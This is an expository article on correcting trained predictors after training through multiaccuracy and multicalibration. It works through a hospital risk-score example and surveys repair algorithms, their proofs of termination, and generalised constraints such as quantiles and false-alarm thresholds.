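# Correcting a trained predictor to meet many constraints at once

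## What it means to correct a predictor after training

Post-hoc correction changes the outputs of a trained model without retraining it. For example, a model's estimates of the chance that a borrower will repay may be right on average but too high for some kinds of people and too low for others. Someone with labelled examples, meaning cases whose outcomes are known, can measure these errors and fit a second function that adjusts each estimate. The unchanged model is called the base predictor, and the labelled examples used to fit the adjustment are called the calibration set.

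The best-developed method of this kind is multicalibration, which searches a list of groups for one where the estimates are off, shifts that group's estimates, and repeats until no listed group fails. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017; published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2018) introduced it as a fairness guarantee. Its motivating example is a lender whose algorithm learns that people in a poor community seldom repay on average. The algorithm gives everyone there the same low score and focuses on distinguishing between other customers. The score is correct for the community as a whole, but members who would have repaid don't get loans.

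### A hospital score

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) opens with a hospital that scores patients for the risk of an adverse event and uses the score to decide who gets a follow-up visit. Suppose the patients fall into four equal-sized cells, according to whether they are over 65 and whether they attend the north clinic.

| Patients (a quarter each) | True event rate | Base predictor |
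|---|---|---|
| Neither over 65 nor at the north clinic | 0.2 | 0.475 |
| Over 65 only | 0.4 | 0.475 |
| North clinic only | 0.4 | 0.475 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.475 |

Write x for what the hospital has recorded about a patient, y for the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not) and f(x) for the score. The true conditional probability is

p*(x) = E[y | x],

the actual frequency of the event among patients with features x. In the example x holds only two facts, so p* is just the middle column of the table. Real records are much longer. Collina, Globus-Harris and Roth (2026), in *Calibration, Decisions, and Collaboration in Learning*, point out that no two patients share exactly the same history and vital signs, so nobody can observe the frequency for one of them, and it is unclear whether a single patient's "true probability" is even a coherent idea. Averages over many patients are a different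 matter. A hospital can always count those, and every requirement below is a requirement on averages.

Calibration is the most familiar one. A predictor is calibrated if

E[y | f(x) = v] = v for every value v that it outputs.

Among patients who score 0.3, in other words, 30% have the event. The usual measure of failure is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

ECE(f) = Σᵥ Pr[f(x) = v] · |E[y | f(x) = v] − v|.

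The expected calibration error (ECE) is the sum, over all scores, of the gap between the score and the outcome frequency, weighted by how often the score occurs. The hospital's base predictor has an ECE of zero because its only score, 0.475, is the average of the four true rates. Any constant predictor that matches the overall average also has an ECE of zero. Roth uses this weakness to motivate stronger conditions in *Uncertain*, a draft textbook on the subject.

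Calibration is still useful to someone who acts on the score. Collina and colleagues prove that if the ECE is at most ε, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, then a person who treats the score as the true probability does at most 2ε worse than under any other rule based on the score alone. The guarantee doesn't cover rules that also use other information, such as a patient's age. Events occur in 65% of patients over 65, since their two cells have rates of 0.4 and 0.9, and in 65% of patients at the north clinic. A score of 0.475 is therefore wrong for a nurse who can see that a patient is over 65.

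### Why people correct a finished model

People who need a better model are often in no position to train one on better data. *Multiaccuracy* (Kim, Ghorbani and Zou, 2018) starts from an audit of three commercial face-analysis systems, which were about 90% accurate at detecting gender on a popular benchmark but whose accuracy differed by as much as 34% between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. A client who buys such a system as a service cannot see its weights, and the provider may have little reason to retrain it. Data on the badly served groups may also be too scarce to train a complex model. The paper's correction method needs only the ability to query the model and a fairly small labelled sample. It assumes nothing about how the model was made, so it applies even to one built to discriminate.

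Owners with full access to a model also have reasons to correct it rather than retrain it. Retraining costs money and could lose the existing model's accuracy, and a more accurate model is not necessarily fairer. In a simulation in *Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, 2026), a random forest often had lower overall error than a linear model but larger errors in the group averages.

Some requirements come up only after training. For example, a developer may test face recognition on well-lit, front-facing pictures, and a customer may use it in the dark. *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) proposes handling such problems the way software firms handle security bugs. Outsiders submit a group that a deployed model predicts poorly for, together with a model that does better on that group. An algorithm checks the improvement on held-out data and merges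 it into the deployed model without retraining. The scheme lowers prediction error and does not aim at calibration, but it shows why a correction method must be able to add new groups after deployment.

Correction requires a calibration set of labelled examples that could have been used for training. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) states that training on part of the data and correcting with the rest must therefore give a stronger guarantee than training on all of it. It cites work by Hansen and colleagues in which, on some benchmark tasks, methods aimed only at ordinary calibration gave better multicalibration than splitting the data did. This is a serious objection for an owner who can retrain the predictor, but it doesn't apply to a client who can't.

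The calibration set also limits which errors a correction can detect. If the hospital's records contain only the healthier patients of some group, the score will appear accurate for that group and the correction will not adjust it. Globus-Harris and colleagues acknowledge that their own scheme has this limitation, and add that it cannot repair errors caused by a failure to record the features that matter.

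### Accuracy and calibration within groups

A group G is a subset of the possible inputs, such as all patients over 65. Groups may overlap, and they need not follow legally protected traits. Multiaccuracy asks that the average prediction match the average outcome in every group on a list, up to a tolerance α:

|E[f(x) − y | x in G]| ≤ α for every listed G.

The base predictor misses by 0.175 for patients over 65 and by 0.175 for the north clinic.

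A predictor might give 0.125 to patients in neither group, 0.475 to those in exactly one, and 0.825 to those in both. Its average over the patients over 65 is 0.65, which is correct. Its averages over the north clinic and the hospital are also correct, so it is exactly multiaccurate. Yet among patients over 65, the event occurs in only 40% of those who score 0.475 and in 90% of those who score 0.825, and these errors cancel in the average.

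Multicalibration rules out that kind of cancelling. It asks for calibration inside every listed group:

E[y | f(x) = v, x in G] = v for every listed G and every value v.

No finite data set can confirm exact equality, so the working definitions allow some error. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues consider only groups above a minimum size and require the gap to be at most α within each group, though they may ignore a fraction α of its members. Collina and colleagues multiply the ECE inside each group by the group's share of the population and require the largest result to be at most ε. Under their definition, the base predictor has an error of 0.5 × 0.175 = 0.0875. A tolerance of 0.01 then places no constraint on a group that makes up 1% of patients, because the ECE cannot exceed 1. What "multicalibrated to within 0.01" means therefore depends on which definition is in use.

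How strict multicalibration is depends on which groups are on the list. If the list contains the whole hospital as well as the two groups, then p*, with scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9, is the only perfectly multicalibrated predictor that gives all patients in a cell the same score. Giving two cells the same score always breaks calibration in at least one group, unless they are the two middle cells, whose rates are equal. The three requirements together raise the score for patients who are both old and at the north clinic from 0.475 to 0.9, even though those patients are not a group on the list.

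With long records and a modest list of groups, many predictors satisfy multicalibration, and most of them are much coarser than the true probabilities p*. A list of every conceivable group would require p* exactly, which nobody can learn from a small sample. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues take a middle course and list all sufficiently large groups that some limited kind of computation can identify, such as every combination of four recorded attributes. The true probabilities satisfy multicalibration for any list, so demands of this type never contradict one another, but demands of other types can.

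### Why recalibrating each group separately fails

Recalibrating a predictor on a single population is easy. For each score v, the hospital collects the cases that received v, measures how often the event happened among them, and uses that frequency as the new score. If the listed groups did not overlap, the hospital would only need to do this once for each group.

But a quarter of its patients are in both groups. Suppose the hospital recalibrates for age and for clinic separately, giving the patients in each group that group's score. Both groups happen to get 0.65, so patients in both get a single score. If the north clinic's rate had been 0.5, they would have had two different scores, with no rule for choosing between them. Each group is now calibrated, but the hospital as a whole is not, because three quarters of its patients score 0.65 and only about 57% of those have the event. The patients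 at the greatest risk, with a true rate of 0.9, also have the same score as patients with a true rate of 0.4.

Adding up the adjustments is no better. Each group needs a shift of 0.175, so patients in both groups receive a score of 0.475 + 0.175 + 0.175 = 0.825. The average score in each group is then about 0.74, while the true rate is 0.65. Both averages have gone from too low to too high because each adjustment was calculated without accounting for the other.

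In this example, the hospital should instead recalibrate each of the four cells, since that recovers p*. This becomes impractical with many groups because, as *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) notes, k groups can split the population into as many as 2ᵏ cells. Twenty groups can make about a million cells, most of which would contain no labelled patients. Okoroafor makes the same point about groups too numerous to list, such as all those a small decision tree can describe.

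So each adjustment has to account for the others. For multiaccuracy, Roth shows that one shift per group is enough if all the shifts are fitted together. Multicalibration is harder because changing a score also changes which patients share that score, and it takes a sequence of repairs.

### From a demand to a constraint

People who depend on a score seldom ask for multicalibration by name. To plan staffing, the manager of the north clinic needs the predicted number of events to be about right, but for 1,000 of the clinic's patients the base predictor implies 475 events, and 650 will happen. A geriatrician who sees patients one at a time has a narrower need. When a patient over 65 scores between 0.4 and 0.5, the actual risk should be in about that range.

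Both demands have the same form. Choose a group G and a range of predictions I, and require that

|E[1{x in G} · 1{f(x) in I} · (y − f(x))]| ≤ α.

The product of the first two factors is 1 for patients who count towards the demand and 0 for everyone else. The constraint is therefore on the average of outcome minus prediction over the patients who count, multiplied by their share of the population. For the clinic manager, G is the north clinic and I is the full range from 0 to 1. For the geriatrician, G is the patients over 65 and I runs from 0.4 to 0.5. The base predictor violates both constraints by 0.0875. The average is positive in both cases, so the scores are too low and a repair must raise them.

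Multiaccuracy is the set of constraints in which I is the full range. Multicalibration combines every listed group with every narrow range. It uses ranges rather than single scores because a model with finely graded scores rarely gives two patients exactly the same score. With ten ranges, and a list made up of the two groups and the whole hospital, there are thirty constraints. Ye and Li write a more general version, in which any weighting of the cases can replace the two switches and other measures of error can replace y − f(x).

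The form is convenient, but people around a hospital will want things that do not obviously fit it. For example, a patients' association might ask that healthy patients over 65 trigger no more false alarms than healthy younger ones. The hospital would need to know whether that can be written as a constraint, and whether any predictor could satisfy it together with calibration. Before promising anything, it also has to know how many labelled patients and how much computing time the repairs will need. The repairs will also change the scores of patients who belong to no group on the list, possibly in the wrong direction.

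## How repeated small repairs satisfy every constraint

Because groups overlap, multicalibration makes its adjustments one at a time and rechecks every constraint after each one. The original algorithm, by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, takes a calibration set and a list of groups, and divides the scores from 0 to 1 into narrow ranges. A slice is the members of one group whose current scores lie in one range, such as patients over 65 who score between 0.4 and 0.5.

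1. Audit the current scores. In each slice, compare the average outcome with the average score, skipping slices that contain almost nobody.
2. Patch a slice whose gap exceeds the tolerance. Add the gap to the score of every case in the slice, and cut off any result below 0 or above 1.
3. Repeat the audit with the new scores until no slice has too large a gap.
4. Store the patches as an ordered list. Each entry holds a group, a range and a shift.
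5. Replay the list on new cases. Start from the base predictor's score and go through the entries in order, adding the shift whenever the case belongs to the group and its score at that point lies in the range.

Replaying the list does not require knowing the new patient's outcome. The order of the entries matters because each patch applies to the score produced by the earlier patches.

In the published version, every case starts with a score of 0.5. To correct an existing model, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues add extra groups to the list, each containing cases that the base predictor scores similarly. The loop can also start from the base predictor's scores, as it does here, because it provably stops from any starting point. At the end, the algorithm replaces the scores in each range with their average to limit the number of different scores the finished predictor can give.

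Reusing the same calibration set for every audit can lead the algorithm to fit chance patterns, because each patch depends on earlier audit results and changes which slices are checked next. To reduce this risk, each audit reveals only limited information. The algorithm submits a slice's average score, and if this is near the average outcome, the audit reports only that the score is close enough. Otherwise, it returns an estimate of the average outcome with random noise added. This keeps the patches from depending too heavily on any one labelled case.

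### Why the repairs come to an end

Suppose a slice S contains a fraction m of the population, and its average outcome exceeds its average score by D. (D is negative if the scores are too high.) The patch changes f to f + D inside S and leaves all other scores alone. The expected squared error, E[(y − f)²], therefore falls by

m · E[(y − f)² − (y − f − D)² | S] = m · (2D · E[y − f | S] − D²) = mD².

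The last step holds because E[y − f | S] is D by definition. Clipping scores to the range [0, 1] cannot increase the error, since every outcome lies in that range.

Now suppose the algorithm patches only slices with a gap of at least a and a share of the population of at least c. Each patch then lowers the squared error by at least ca². The squared error is at most 1 to begin with and can't fall below 0, so there can be at most

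1/(ca²)

patches. If a is 0.1 and c is 0.05, the limit is 2,000.

In the original algorithm, c is quite small. Let α be the tolerance, λ the width of a range and γ the population share of the smallest group. The algorithm skips slices that make up less than a fraction αλ of their group, so the smallest slice it may patch makes up a fraction αλγ of the population. Substituting this for c limits the number of patches to 1/(α³λγ), up to a constant factor. With all three set to 0.1, that is 100,000 patches. This is a worst case, and the hospital example needs only a handful.

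Adding groups makes every audit slower but does not raise the maximum number of patches, so the stored predictor stays compact. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that its size depends on the tolerance, the size of the smallest group and the work needed to check whether a case belongs to a group, but not on the number of groups.

In practice the algorithm has only an estimate of D. If the estimate is off by e, the squared error falls by m(D² − e²) instead of mD². The patch therefore still reduces the squared error as long as e is smaller in magnitude than D.

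Repairing one constraint can break another. Half of the north clinic's patients are over 65, so raising the scores of the over-65s also raises the clinic's average score. If that average was correct, it is now too high, and a later patch has to lower it. But the algorithm cannot return to an earlier set of scores, because every patch lowers the same squared error.

A single measure of progress works for all the constraints because the true conditional probability p* satisfies all of them. For outcomes of 0 or 1, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

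E[(y − f)²] = E[(f − p*)²] + E[p*(1 − p*)].

The expected squared error has two parts. The first is the squared distance between the scores and the true probabilities, p*. The second is the randomness that remains even when p* is known, and no patch affects it. Since every patch lowers the total error, it brings the scores as a whole closer to p*. The argument would fail if p* itself violated the constraints.

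### Repairing the hospital's scores

The hospital's list contains three groups: patients over 65, patients at the north clinic and the whole hospital. The base predictor gives everyone 0.475. With so few different scores, the audit can check each one separately instead of grouping them into ranges. The table shows one possible order of repairs.

| Patch | Neither | Over 65 only | North clinic only | Both | Squared distance from truth |
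|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base predictor | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.0669 |
| 1. Over 65, scoring 0.475: add 0.175 | 0.475 | 0.65 | 0.475 | 0.65 | 0.0516 |
| 2. North clinic, scoring 0.475: subtract 0.075 | 0.475 | 0.65 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.0502 |
| 3. North clinic, scoring 0.65: add 0.25 | 0.475 | 0.65 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.0345 |
| 4. Whole hospital, scoring 0.475: subtract 0.275 | 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.0156 |
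| 5. Over 65, scoring 0.65: subtract 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0 |

The first patch covers half the patients and shifts their scores by 0.175, so the formula predicts a fall of 0.5 × 0.175² = 0.0153, which matches the table. The patch makes the score less accurate for patients who are over 65 but not at the north clinic. Their true rate is 0.4, and their score rises from 0.475 to 0.65. The gain for patients in both groups outweighs this error, and the fifth patch corrects it.

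The first patch also makes the next two possible. Before it, all the north clinic's patients had the same score. Afterwards, those over 65 score 0.65 and the others 0.475, so an audit of the clinic can separate them by score. This is how the algorithm finds the high risk of patients who are both at the north clinic and over 65. When the hospital later replays the patches for a new patient in both groups, the score goes from 0.475 to 0.65 to 0.9, and the other three patches do not apply.

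Multiaccuracy stops earlier. Its audits do not divide groups by score, so each patch shifts an entire group by the same amount. After any number of patches, a person's score is still the starting score plus one amount if they are over 65 and another if they attend the north clinic. The true rates do not follow this pattern, because either fact alone adds 0.2 to the risk and the two together add 0.7. The patches move the scores towards the multiaccurate ones from the earlier example, 0.125, 0.475, 0.475 and 0.825. Each of these is 0.075 from the true rate, so their squared distance from the true rates is 0.0056.

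The scores approach these values gradually because each patch partly undoes the others. Suppose the hospital checks the over-65s, the north clinic and the whole hospital in turn, and patches any group whose average is off by more than 0.01. All three groups pass after 16 patches, while the theoretical limit is 20,000.

This result requires the whole hospital to be on the list. If the list has only the two smaller groups, the scores approach 0.475, 0.592, 0.592 and 0.708. Both groups' averages are then correct, but the hospital's average is 0.592 instead of 0.475.

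The multiaccurate scores need three more patches to become multicalibrated. Across the whole hospital, the event rate is 0.2 among patients who score 0.125, 0.4 among those who score 0.475 and 0.9 among those who score 0.825. Correcting each of these scores gives the true rates.

### Letting a learning algorithm find the errors

Someone has to write the list of groups, and the groups that matter may not be obvious. Multiaccuracy Boost, the method of Kim and colleagues, uses a learning algorithm instead. In each round this auditor, which might be a ridge regression or a decision tree, tries to predict the model's error f(x) − y from the features. It returns a function h(x) between −1 and 1 that is positive where the scores seem too high. If

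E[h(x) · (f(x) − y)] > α,

the method corrects the scores and starts another round. Otherwise it stops. The correction multiplies each score by e^(−ηh(x)), up to rescaling, where η sets the size of the step. Cases with a large h(x) therefore move further than cases with a small one, whereas an ordinary patch moves a whole slice equally.

In the hospital example, a linear regression on age and clinic would estimate the base predictor's error as 0.35 for patients in neither group, 0 for those in one group and −0.35 for those in both. Subtracting these estimates from 0.475 would give the multiaccurate scores in one step, because the regression fits all the shifts together. A decision tree that splits on both features would find the error in each of the four cells. Choosing an auditor thus replaces choosing the list, and the final guarantee covers only patterns that the auditor can find.

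Each round runs the auditor separately on all cases, on those that the base predictor scored at most 0.5, and on those that it scored above 0.5, then uses the result with the largest error. False alarms and missed cases may have different causes, and a simple auditor may find a cause more easily when it examines one kind of mistake at a time. The split also helps protect groups for which the base predictor was already accurate. The split stays fixed, whereas the slices in multicalibration change with the current scores, so the final predictor is multiaccurate but not necessarily calibrated within groups.

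### Correction as a two-player game

Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective on Multicalibration*, describe these algorithms as a game. In each round a learner chooses a predictor f, and an adversary chooses a group G, a range I and a sign s, which is +1 or −1. The learner's penalty is

½ + ½ · s · E[1{x in G} · 1{f(x) in I} · (f(x) − y)].

The sign lets the adversary penalise scores that are too high or too low. With p*, the penalty is exactly ½ whatever the adversary chooses. If no choice raises the penalty for f above ½ + ε, then f violates no constraint by more than 2ε.

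Each player can use either of two strategies. A best response is the best choice against what the other player has just done. A no-regret strategy adjusts gradually, so that over many rounds it does almost as well on average as the best single choice in hindsight. Different pairings of these strategies produce different correction algorithms.

The original algorithm pairs a no-regret learner with an adversary that gives best responses. The learner uses gradient descent, which takes small steps in the direction that lowers the penalty. The adversary performs the audit by searching for the worst violation. If the predictor had a large violation in every round, the adversary would find it every time and the learner's average penalty would stay well above ½, which a no-regret strategy rules out. So at least one round must produce a nearly multicalibrated predictor, and a test on a few more labelled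 cases can identify it.

When both players use no-regret strategies, the adversary keeps a weight on every constraint and updates the weights with one new labelled case per round. This takes fewer labelled cases than repeated full audits. But the guarantee applies to the average over all rounds, so the hospital would have to score each patient with a stored predictor picked at random. Two identical patients could get different scores, which may be hard to defend in a clinic.

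Another pairing suits cases that arrive one at a time from a population that may keep changing. The adversary sets its weights first, and the learner responds with a randomised score that does well whatever the outcome. This pairing doesn't need a fixed calibration set, but the outcomes must become known along the way.

The game also shows which parts of an algorithm can be replaced. Haghtalab and colleagues replace gradient descent with Hedge, a no-regret method that multiplies weights instead of adding to them. The learner then needs no labelled data of its own, because it can work out the score of any case from the past constraints that applied to that case, much as the original algorithm replays its patches. For a prediction with k possible outcomes, the number of audits grows with ln k, which is about 7 when k is 1,000. In an earlier method, the number of audits grew with k.

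One experiment compared several versions of the method on census income data, with 130 groups and 50 rounds. Gradient descent against a best-response auditor left the largest violations on test data, averaging 0.083 over ten runs. Hedge against the same kind of auditor left 0.064, and a refined form of Hedge on both sides left 0.027. Gradient descent still had violations of 0.053 on the training data, so slow progress explains part of its test violations. Hedge with a best-response auditor had removed every violation from the training data, so its remaining test violations came from overfitting. An auditor that changes its weights gradually may reduce overfitting, but this has not been proved.

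### Giving the model its own score as a feature

A slice combines a group with a range of scores. A decision tree that takes the current score as an input can find slices without being given a list of them, since it can split on age and then on the score. *MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in a correction method that runs on production models at Meta. The user names the features that matter, such as age and country, but does not have to define groups.

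In each round, MCGrad fits gradient-boosted trees, a sum of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left. The trees take the features and the current score f as inputs. MCGrad adds their output to the log-odds of the score, log(f/(1 − f)), which keeps the new score between 0 and 1. The new score then becomes an input to the next round.

One round is not enough in general. The trees remove errors from slices defined by the old scores, but calibration concerns the new ones, and the new scores sort the cases into different slices. Take the hospital again, with trees that are allowed only one split each. In the first round all patients have the same score, so the trees can use only age and clinic, and only separately. They produce scores of roughly 0.13, 0.47, 0.47 and 0.83. In the second round a tree can split on the score at, say, 0.6, which isolates the patients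 in both groups. The trees can now reach the true rates. (MCGrad's default trees are deeper and could find all four cells in the first round, but the same difficulty arises with more complicated data.)

If a round leaves the scores unchanged, the old and new slices are the same. The trees then have nothing left to correct, and the scores are multicalibrated for every slice that such trees can describe.

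Tax and colleagues add three safeguards to make this work on large data sets. Boosted trees take small steps by design, so their total correction tends to be slightly too weak, and later rounds would waste many trees making up the difference. MCGrad therefore multiplies all the log-odds after each round by one fitted number, usually a little above 1.

Another safeguard is against extreme scores. A tree may isolate the lowest-scoring cases, and if none of them had the event in the training data, it could push their scores almost to zero. To limit this, MCGrad requires the sum of f(x)(1 − f(x)) over the cases in each leaf, or end group, of a tree to be at least 20. A leaf therefore needs 80 cases if they all have a score of 0.5, but about 2,000 if they all have a score of 0.01. Requiring only a minimum number of cases per leaf would not fully prevent the problem.

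MCGrad sets aside part of the calibration set to measure log loss, an error measure that penalizes confident mistakes heavily. It stops adding rounds when this loss rises, then refits the chosen number of rounds on all the data. If the first round raises the loss, MCGrad leaves the base predictor unchanged.

MCGrad has a weaker theoretical guarantee than patching. Tax and colleagues show that the training loss never rises from one round to the next. They also bound the remaining multicalibration error in terms of how much the scores still change between rounds and how far each round's trees fall short of the best possible fit. The bound is useful only if both become small. Early stopping may end training before that happens, because it depends on the log loss rather than the constraints.

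### Why rounding scores causes trouble

The width of the ranges in the original algorithm is a compromise, because narrow ranges contain so few labelled cases that the measured gaps are mostly noise, while wide ranges combine cases that need different corrections.

The hospital example shows how a wide range can spoil a correct score. After the second patch in the table, north clinic patients under 65 have a score of 0.4, which is their true rate, and patients in neither group still have a score of 0.475. With ranges of width 0.1, both scores fall between 0.4 and 0.5. In an audit of the whole hospital, the average score in this range is 0.4375 and the event rate is 0.3, so the patch lowers both scores by 0.1375. The clinic patients' score drops from the correct 0.4 to 0.2625, and a later patch has to raise it again. Some later algorithms round the scores themselves at every step. *Augmented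 Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* calls it folk wisdom that the errors from a badly chosen width then build up.

That paper analyses a general form of the approach used in MCGrad. Each round calls an ERM oracle, a routine that returns the function in a class that best fits given weighted data. This function takes the features x and the current score u and returns a new score. The algorithm stops when a round lowers the squared error by less than a set amount α. If the oracle is exact, this happens after at most 1/α successful rounds.

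The algorithm stops only when the oracle can't find an update in the class that lowers the squared error by more than α. The final scores therefore have no large violation that an update in the class could repair, so the guarantee depends on which updates the class contains. In the table, b(x) is any test function from a chosen collection, such as one that is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, and η is any step size.

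| Updates that the class must contain | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| Add η · b(x) to the score | Multiaccuracy |
| Add η · b(x), but only if the score lies in a given range | Multicalibration, after a final rounding |
| Add η, but only if the score and b(x) each lie in a given range | Calibration among cases that share both a score range and a range of b(x), after a final rounding |

With a richer class, the algorithm can also finish in fewer rounds. If each update can change only one range, small violations may remain in every range and add up to a large error. Reaching a multicalibration error of ε then requires α to be about ε⁴. If one update can raise some ranges and lower others, the oracle can act on the combined error, and α only has to be about ε². For ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, this lowers the limit from 10,000 rounds to 100.

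The oracle can still use ranges as patterns, but the scores stay unrounded until the end. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* proves that this final rounding is necessary in general. Its example has a single feature x, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an event rate that alternates between x + ζ and x − ζ across many thin strips. Updates built from straight lines cannot follow these rapid changes, so the scores settle close to x. Nearly every case then has its own score, and nearly every score is wrong by about ζ. If ζ is 0.1, the calibration error is at least 0.05. Rounding gives the same score to cases from many neighbouring strips, so their errors cancel.

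Rounding only at the end lets the owner try several widths without repeating the boosting. But the class of updates must still be rich enough to single out ranges of scores, and a richer class needs more labelled data. The proof also assumes that the oracle comes close to the best function in its class, which ordinary tree-fitting software may fail to do because it chooses one split at a time.

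## Which requirements can be written as constraints

All the constraints so far compare a score with an average outcome, but some requirements concern other quantities. The hospital's bed manager may want to know, for each patient, the number of days within which 90% of similar patients will have gone home. The patients' association wants healthy patients over 65 to trigger false alarms no more often than healthy younger patients. The repair loop can handle both requirements if the hospital changes how it measures error.

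### Changing the measure of error

Deng, Dwork and Zhang (2023), in *HappyMap*, replace the difference between prediction and outcome with a general error function s. The requirement becomes

|E[c(f(x), x) · s(f(x), y)]| ≤ α for every test c on a list.

The test c determines which cases the constraint covers, as the switches for group and range did before. Setting s = f(x) − y gives the earlier constraints with the sign reversed.

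For the bed manager, let f(x) be the predicted number of days, y the actual length of stay, and

s = 1{y ≤ f(x)} − 0.9,

where 1{…} is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if not. If only 80% of the patients over 65 leave by their predicted day, s averages −0.1 in that group and the repair has to raise their predictions.

For false alarms, the hospital also has to change what it corrects. An alarm occurs when a patient's score h(x) exceeds a threshold, so the hospital can keep the scores and correct the threshold λ(x) instead. With

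s = 1{y = 0} · (0.1 − 1{h(x) > λ(x)}),

the average of s in a group is zero when exactly 10% of its healthy members trigger an alarm. The association's demand therefore fits the form once someone chooses a common target rate, here 10%.

A requirement of this form can have useless solutions. Predicting a stay of 1,000 days for everyone ensures that at least 90% of patients leave within the predicted time. Requiring exactly 90% rules this out, but Deng and colleagues point out that a random rule can still meet the requirement by predicting an enormous number for 90% of patients and a number that is always too low for the rest. Adding tests that depend on f(x) excludes this too, because 90% of the patients with a prediction of four days must then leave within four days. The paper also shows that, under some conditions on how outcomes vary, correcting a good predictor does limited harm. If the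 starting predictions have a mean squared distance of β from the true 90% points, the mean squared distance of the corrected ones is at most a constant multiple of β.

The test c can also be a weight. Suppose a second hospital with older patients wants to use the same predictor. If c(x) is the frequency of patients with features x at the second hospital divided by their frequency at the first, an average weighted by c at the first hospital equals a plain average at the second. Deng and colleagues use this to guarantee coverage at a hospital that supplied no data. The guarantee requires that patients with the same records have the same distribution of stays at both hospitals, and that the list of tests include a weight close to the right one. Any remaining mismatch adds to the error.

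### Correcting many outputs at once

Zhang, Roth and Zhang (2024), in *Fair Risk Control*, extend the form to predictors with many outputs, such as a language model that gives a probability to every possible next word. Their requirement is

E[⟨s(f, x, h, y, D), g(f(x), x)⟩] ≤ α for every test g in a list 𝒢.

Here s and g are lists of numbers of equal length, and the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The base predictor's output is h(x), and D is the population. The list contains both g and −g to limit errors in both directions. The error s can depend on the whole function f, not just its value for one case, so it can compare a case's output with the average output across the population.

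When some g violates the requirement, the repair is

f_new(x) = Proj( f(x) − η · g(f(x), x) ).

The step has a fixed size, η. Proj replaces a result outside the allowed set with the nearest allowed one, for example the nearest list of probabilities that add up to 1. The patches in the original algorithm moved a slice by its measured gap, but here the gap no longer determines how far to go. For example, a hospital that learns that 80% of patients left in time instead of 90% still doesn't know how many days to add.

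Zhang and colleagues prove that the loop stops under four assumptions:

1. There is a potential 𝓛, a single number computed from f, whose gradient is s. It is smooth, meaning that its slope changes at a rate of at most K.
2. Replacing an output with the nearest allowed one never raises 𝓛.
3. The average squared length of every test g is at most B.
4. 𝓛 starts no higher than C_u and can never fall below C_l.

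The gradient gives the slope of 𝓛 in every direction. A step of size η against a test with a violation above α would therefore lower 𝓛 by more than ηα if the slope stayed constant. The slope may change along the way, but smoothness limits the loss from this to η²KB/2. Choosing η = α/(KB) makes the net fall at least α²/(2KB), so the number of patches is at most

2KB(C_u − C_l)/α².

For ordinary scores, the potential is half the expected squared error, with K = 1, B = 1 and C_u − C_l at most ½. With a tolerance of 0.05, the correction then takes at most 400 patches.

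### Why the potential matters

The potential plays the part that squared error played in the original algorithm. Without it, nothing prevents one repair from undoing another forever.

The bed manager's error has a potential called the pinball loss, which is 0.9 times the number of days by which a prediction is too short, or 0.1 times the number of days by which it is too long. Its slope jumps at the patient's actual length of stay, so it is not smooth for a single patient. Its average over patients is smooth if their stays are spread out, and K is then the highest density of stays at any point. If a quarter of patients stay for exactly the same length of time, the share who have gone home may jump from 70% to 95% at that point, so no prediction gives exactly 90%.

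Zhang and colleagues face the same difficulty when correcting thresholds, and they handle it by adding random noise to the base predictor's scores. One of their experiments uses uniform noise of width 0.01, which keeps the density of each score at or below 100. K can still be as large as 100, and the limit on patches grows in proportion to K.

Some requirements have the right form but break the assumptions. Deng and colleagues note that s can be a loss, so that the constraint limits the average loss in each group. Suppose the hospital sets s = (f(x) − y)² with a tolerance of 0.1. The base predictor's squared error among patients over 65 is 0.258, which becomes 0.129 after multiplying by their share of the population. This exceeds the tolerance, whereas predicting the true rates would give 0.0825 and satisfy the constraint. But the update rule subtracts η from the scores of patients over 65.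 Those scores are already too low, so the error grows and the rule subtracts again, until the scores reach zero and the constraint's value is 0.325. The function (f − y)³/3 has the right gradient, but raising negative scores to zero increases it, which violates the second assumption.

With several outputs, a potential may not exist. For example, with two outputs f₁ and f₂, the error s = (f₂, −f₁) is not the gradient of any function. Repairs that follow this error move the outputs in a circle.

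### Properties that minimize a loss

Noarov and Roth (2023), in *The Scope of Multicalibration*, identify which properties of an outcome's distribution, such as its mean, median or variance, a correction can target. A property is elicitable if some loss function has its lowest expected value exactly when the prediction equals the property, whatever the distribution. For example, the mean minimizes expected squared error, and the 90th percentile minimizes expected pinball loss. The slope of the loss then serves as the error function s, since it averages zero when the prediction equals the property.

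The main theorem applies to continuous properties under mild technical conditions. If a property is elicitable, a predictor that gives its true value for every case is always calibrated, but if the property is not elicitable, there are populations on which that predictor is not calibrated.

Elicitability matters because calibration pools all cases with the same prediction. Suppose two kinds of patients both have the value v for some elicitable property. The expected loss in the pool is a weighted average of the two expected losses, and both are lowest at v, so the pool also has the value v. For other properties, pooling can change the value, and Noarov and Roth need only two kinds of patients to build a case where a perfect predictor is not calibrated.

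For elicitable properties, each patch in their repair method finds the worst slice and moves its predictions to the best value on a grid of m values. The method needs at most (C_init − C_opt) · m²/K patches, where C_init is the base predictor's expected loss and C_opt is the expected loss of the true values. For the hospital's base predictor, with half the squared error as the loss and a grid of 100 values, the limit is 334. A better base predictor has a lower C_init and therefore a lower limit. For cases that arrive one at a time, *Efficient Swap Multicalibration of Elicitable Properties* (2025) extends the theory from group-membership tests to tests that take any values between −1 and 1.

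### Why variance needs the mean

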